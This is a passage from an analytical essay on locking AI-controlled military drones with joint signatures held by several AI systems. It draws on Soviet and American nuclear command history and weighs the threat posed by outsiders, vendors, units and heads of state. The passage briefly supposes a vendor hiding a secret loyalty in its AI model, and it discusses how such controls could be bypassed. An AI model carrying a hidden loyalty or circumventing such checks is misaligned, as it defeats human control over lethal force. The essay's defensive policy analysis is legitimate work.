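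The chief of the General Staff had backed a failed coup and had a strong motive to present himself as responsible, so his account is weak evidence. Boldyrev knew the system best, but Tsypkin also cites the head of the Soviet defence industry's governing commission, who said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted a scientist who feared that the plotters had obtained both the president's and the defence minister's codes. In early September the American senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about control of the weapons and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

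Some institutions did use the time. Tsypkin reports that the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. But Sokov describes an alert order that bypassed those commanders, and a former navigator told him that ground staff at a base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft. The air force commander openly opposed the coup, but in Sokov's account he couldn't prevent this. An alert is well short of a launch, and the Khabarovsk story has a single unnamed source.

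Sokov sees a general problem behind these events. A nuclear force must work even after an enemy kills the leader, so authority has to pass to someone else when the leader falls silent, and plotters can therefore gain it by silencing the leader. By his count, this took only three officials, the two with briefcases and the head of the KGB. The drone's quorum should therefore stay at three no matter how many hosts are silent, just as no substation relay may trip a breaker alone when the others stop responding.

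Russia's response was mostly organizational. President Yeltsin took the leaders' bodyguards and communications away from the KGB, but Tsypkin knows of no change to the command system itself. The Soviet Union had also relied on people for its ordinary safeguards. According to Bellovin, it turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 and kept a system in which the military, the KGB and a political officer shared control. This was a quorum of three institutions, and the leaders of two of them acted together in the coup.

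Joint signing would improve on both superpowers' nuclear systems because the signature is both the permission to act and the key. The Moscow Times distinguishes authorizing codes, which convey a leader's permission, from enabling codes, which make a launch possible, and says the enabling codes gave Soviet commanders more power than their political leaders. The American president's card likewise carries authorization codes, while encrypted PAL codes are kept at air bases. Someone with the enabling codes can in principle act without permission. With the drone, no general has a separate code that would make the approvals unnecessary.

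### What people can do that a lock cannot

Suppose a faction has captured three of the drone's five hosts. Its commands carry valid signatures, so the lock will accept them. The lock will also reject orders from the lawful government if that government controls only two hosts. It has no way to distinguish the legitimate side, and here it helps the wrong one. A human weapons officer could at least check outside sources, such as radio news, to judge which side is legitimate.

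Some officers have refused in such moments. Besides Thiry, Tertrais mentions Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to launch a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962. During the 1991 coup, the commander of the Soviet missile forces visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles, reportedly to reassure Washington, though historians disagree about his motives.

These cases show that refusal is possible, but not that it is likely, because officers who would have obeyed a terrible order but never received one go unrecorded. Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that American launch officers practise every day to act automatically. The Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from duty for asking how he would know whether an order was legal. If enemy missiles seemed to be on their way, the president would have under seven minutes to decide, which would leave the crews almost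 no time to question anything. An army of robots would also have few people left who could refuse.

Procedures can change quickly when circumstances do. In January 1990, nationalists in Soviet Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. A participant told Sokov that civilians blocked a runway to stop bombers from flying the weapons out, and that a crew cleared the way by firing a cannon into the concrete. The government then withdrew nuclear weapons from nearly all the smaller republics, probably by early 1991. Locks would have made stolen weapons harder to use but would not have prevented the theft. Because the withdrawal was so fast, record-keeping suffered and some storage sites received more warheads than they could safely hold.

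The drone's lock has no comparable flexibility. If a war makes two developers unreachable and a third turns out to be compromised, the lock still requires three signatures. Someone has to replace its key or firmware, and the safeguards on such changes make this slow, whereas an officer with a rulebook could have adapted the same afternoon. The delay protects against a faction that invents an emergency, but it also hampers a government's response to a real one.

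A lock can also lead people to relax the rules around it. PALs let generals place nuclear weapons closer to the enemy, and the new Minuteman codes let crews sleep on duty. Neither decision was necessarily wrong, but each gave up some of the safety that the lock had added. A ministry with locked drones might put more of them on patrol over cities, or stop asking human officers to review each strike because three AI systems already do.

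### Outsiders, vendors, subordinate units and heads of state

Whether a lock or a rule works better depends on who is trying to misuse the drone.

| Adversary | Protection from a rule alone | Protection from a lock with joint signing |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who captures a drone | almost none | strong until the outsider rebuilds the mechanism |
| Vendor of one AI system | depends on whether anyone checks its software | strong if the vendor has one share and did not build the lock |
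| Subordinate unit | depends on comrades and superiors | strong unless the unit has tools and time |
| Head of state | depends on people who dare to refuse | depends on signers whom the head of state cannot dismiss or deceive |

Locks have their clearest advantage over procedural rules against outsiders such as thieves, who have no reason to follow the rules. PALs began largely as a defence against the capture of weapons, and Bellovin stresses that they were not meant to guard against American launch officers. A lock cannot stop outsiders who deceive the signers into giving valid signatures, as the digital-asset thieves described earlier did.

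A vendor that has hidden a secret loyalty in its AI model can ignore a regulation without anyone noticing, but joint signing limits it to one vote. The vendor that makes the lock is more dangerous because it knows how the lock works. Ukraine's best hope of taking control of its missiles was the Kharkiv institute, whose engineers already understood such systems. A company that supplied both an AI system and the lock could probably bypass the other four signers faster than anyone else, so procurement rules should require different vendors for the two.

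The evidence on subordinate units is mixed. The spoon and string suggest that rules restrain bored or curious crews rather poorly. Yet Britain armed some of its air-dropped nuclear bombs with a bicycle lock key until 1998, and in 2013 Tertrais wrote that the commanders of its missile submarines could still launch without any code from outside. No British crew is known to have tried. Discipline, selection and a large crew may be enough on a submarine, where a launch needs a lot of cooperation and thieves can't easily get in. A drone unit has fewer people to persuade, which strengthens the case for a lock.

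Heads of state are the hardest people to constrain. According to *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018), no US Cabinet member can curb a president's order to use nuclear weapons. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, presents this as less worrying because a president would consult senior officials and would not contact the forces directly. But consultation gives those officials a chance to object, not a veto, and they may have only minutes to do it. Blair thought that no system of safeguards could reliably prevent misconduct at the very top of a government.

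American nuclear locks were never supposed to stop the president, so their record doesn't show whether a lock could. Joint signing would try to stop a leader by giving the key to people outside the chain of command. Its success would depend heavily on how much time the leader had. A leader with ten years could replace the developers one contract at a time. One who lost an election and wanted to stay in office would have a few weeks. That is probably too little time to replace three developers lawfully but enough to rewire a hundred drones.
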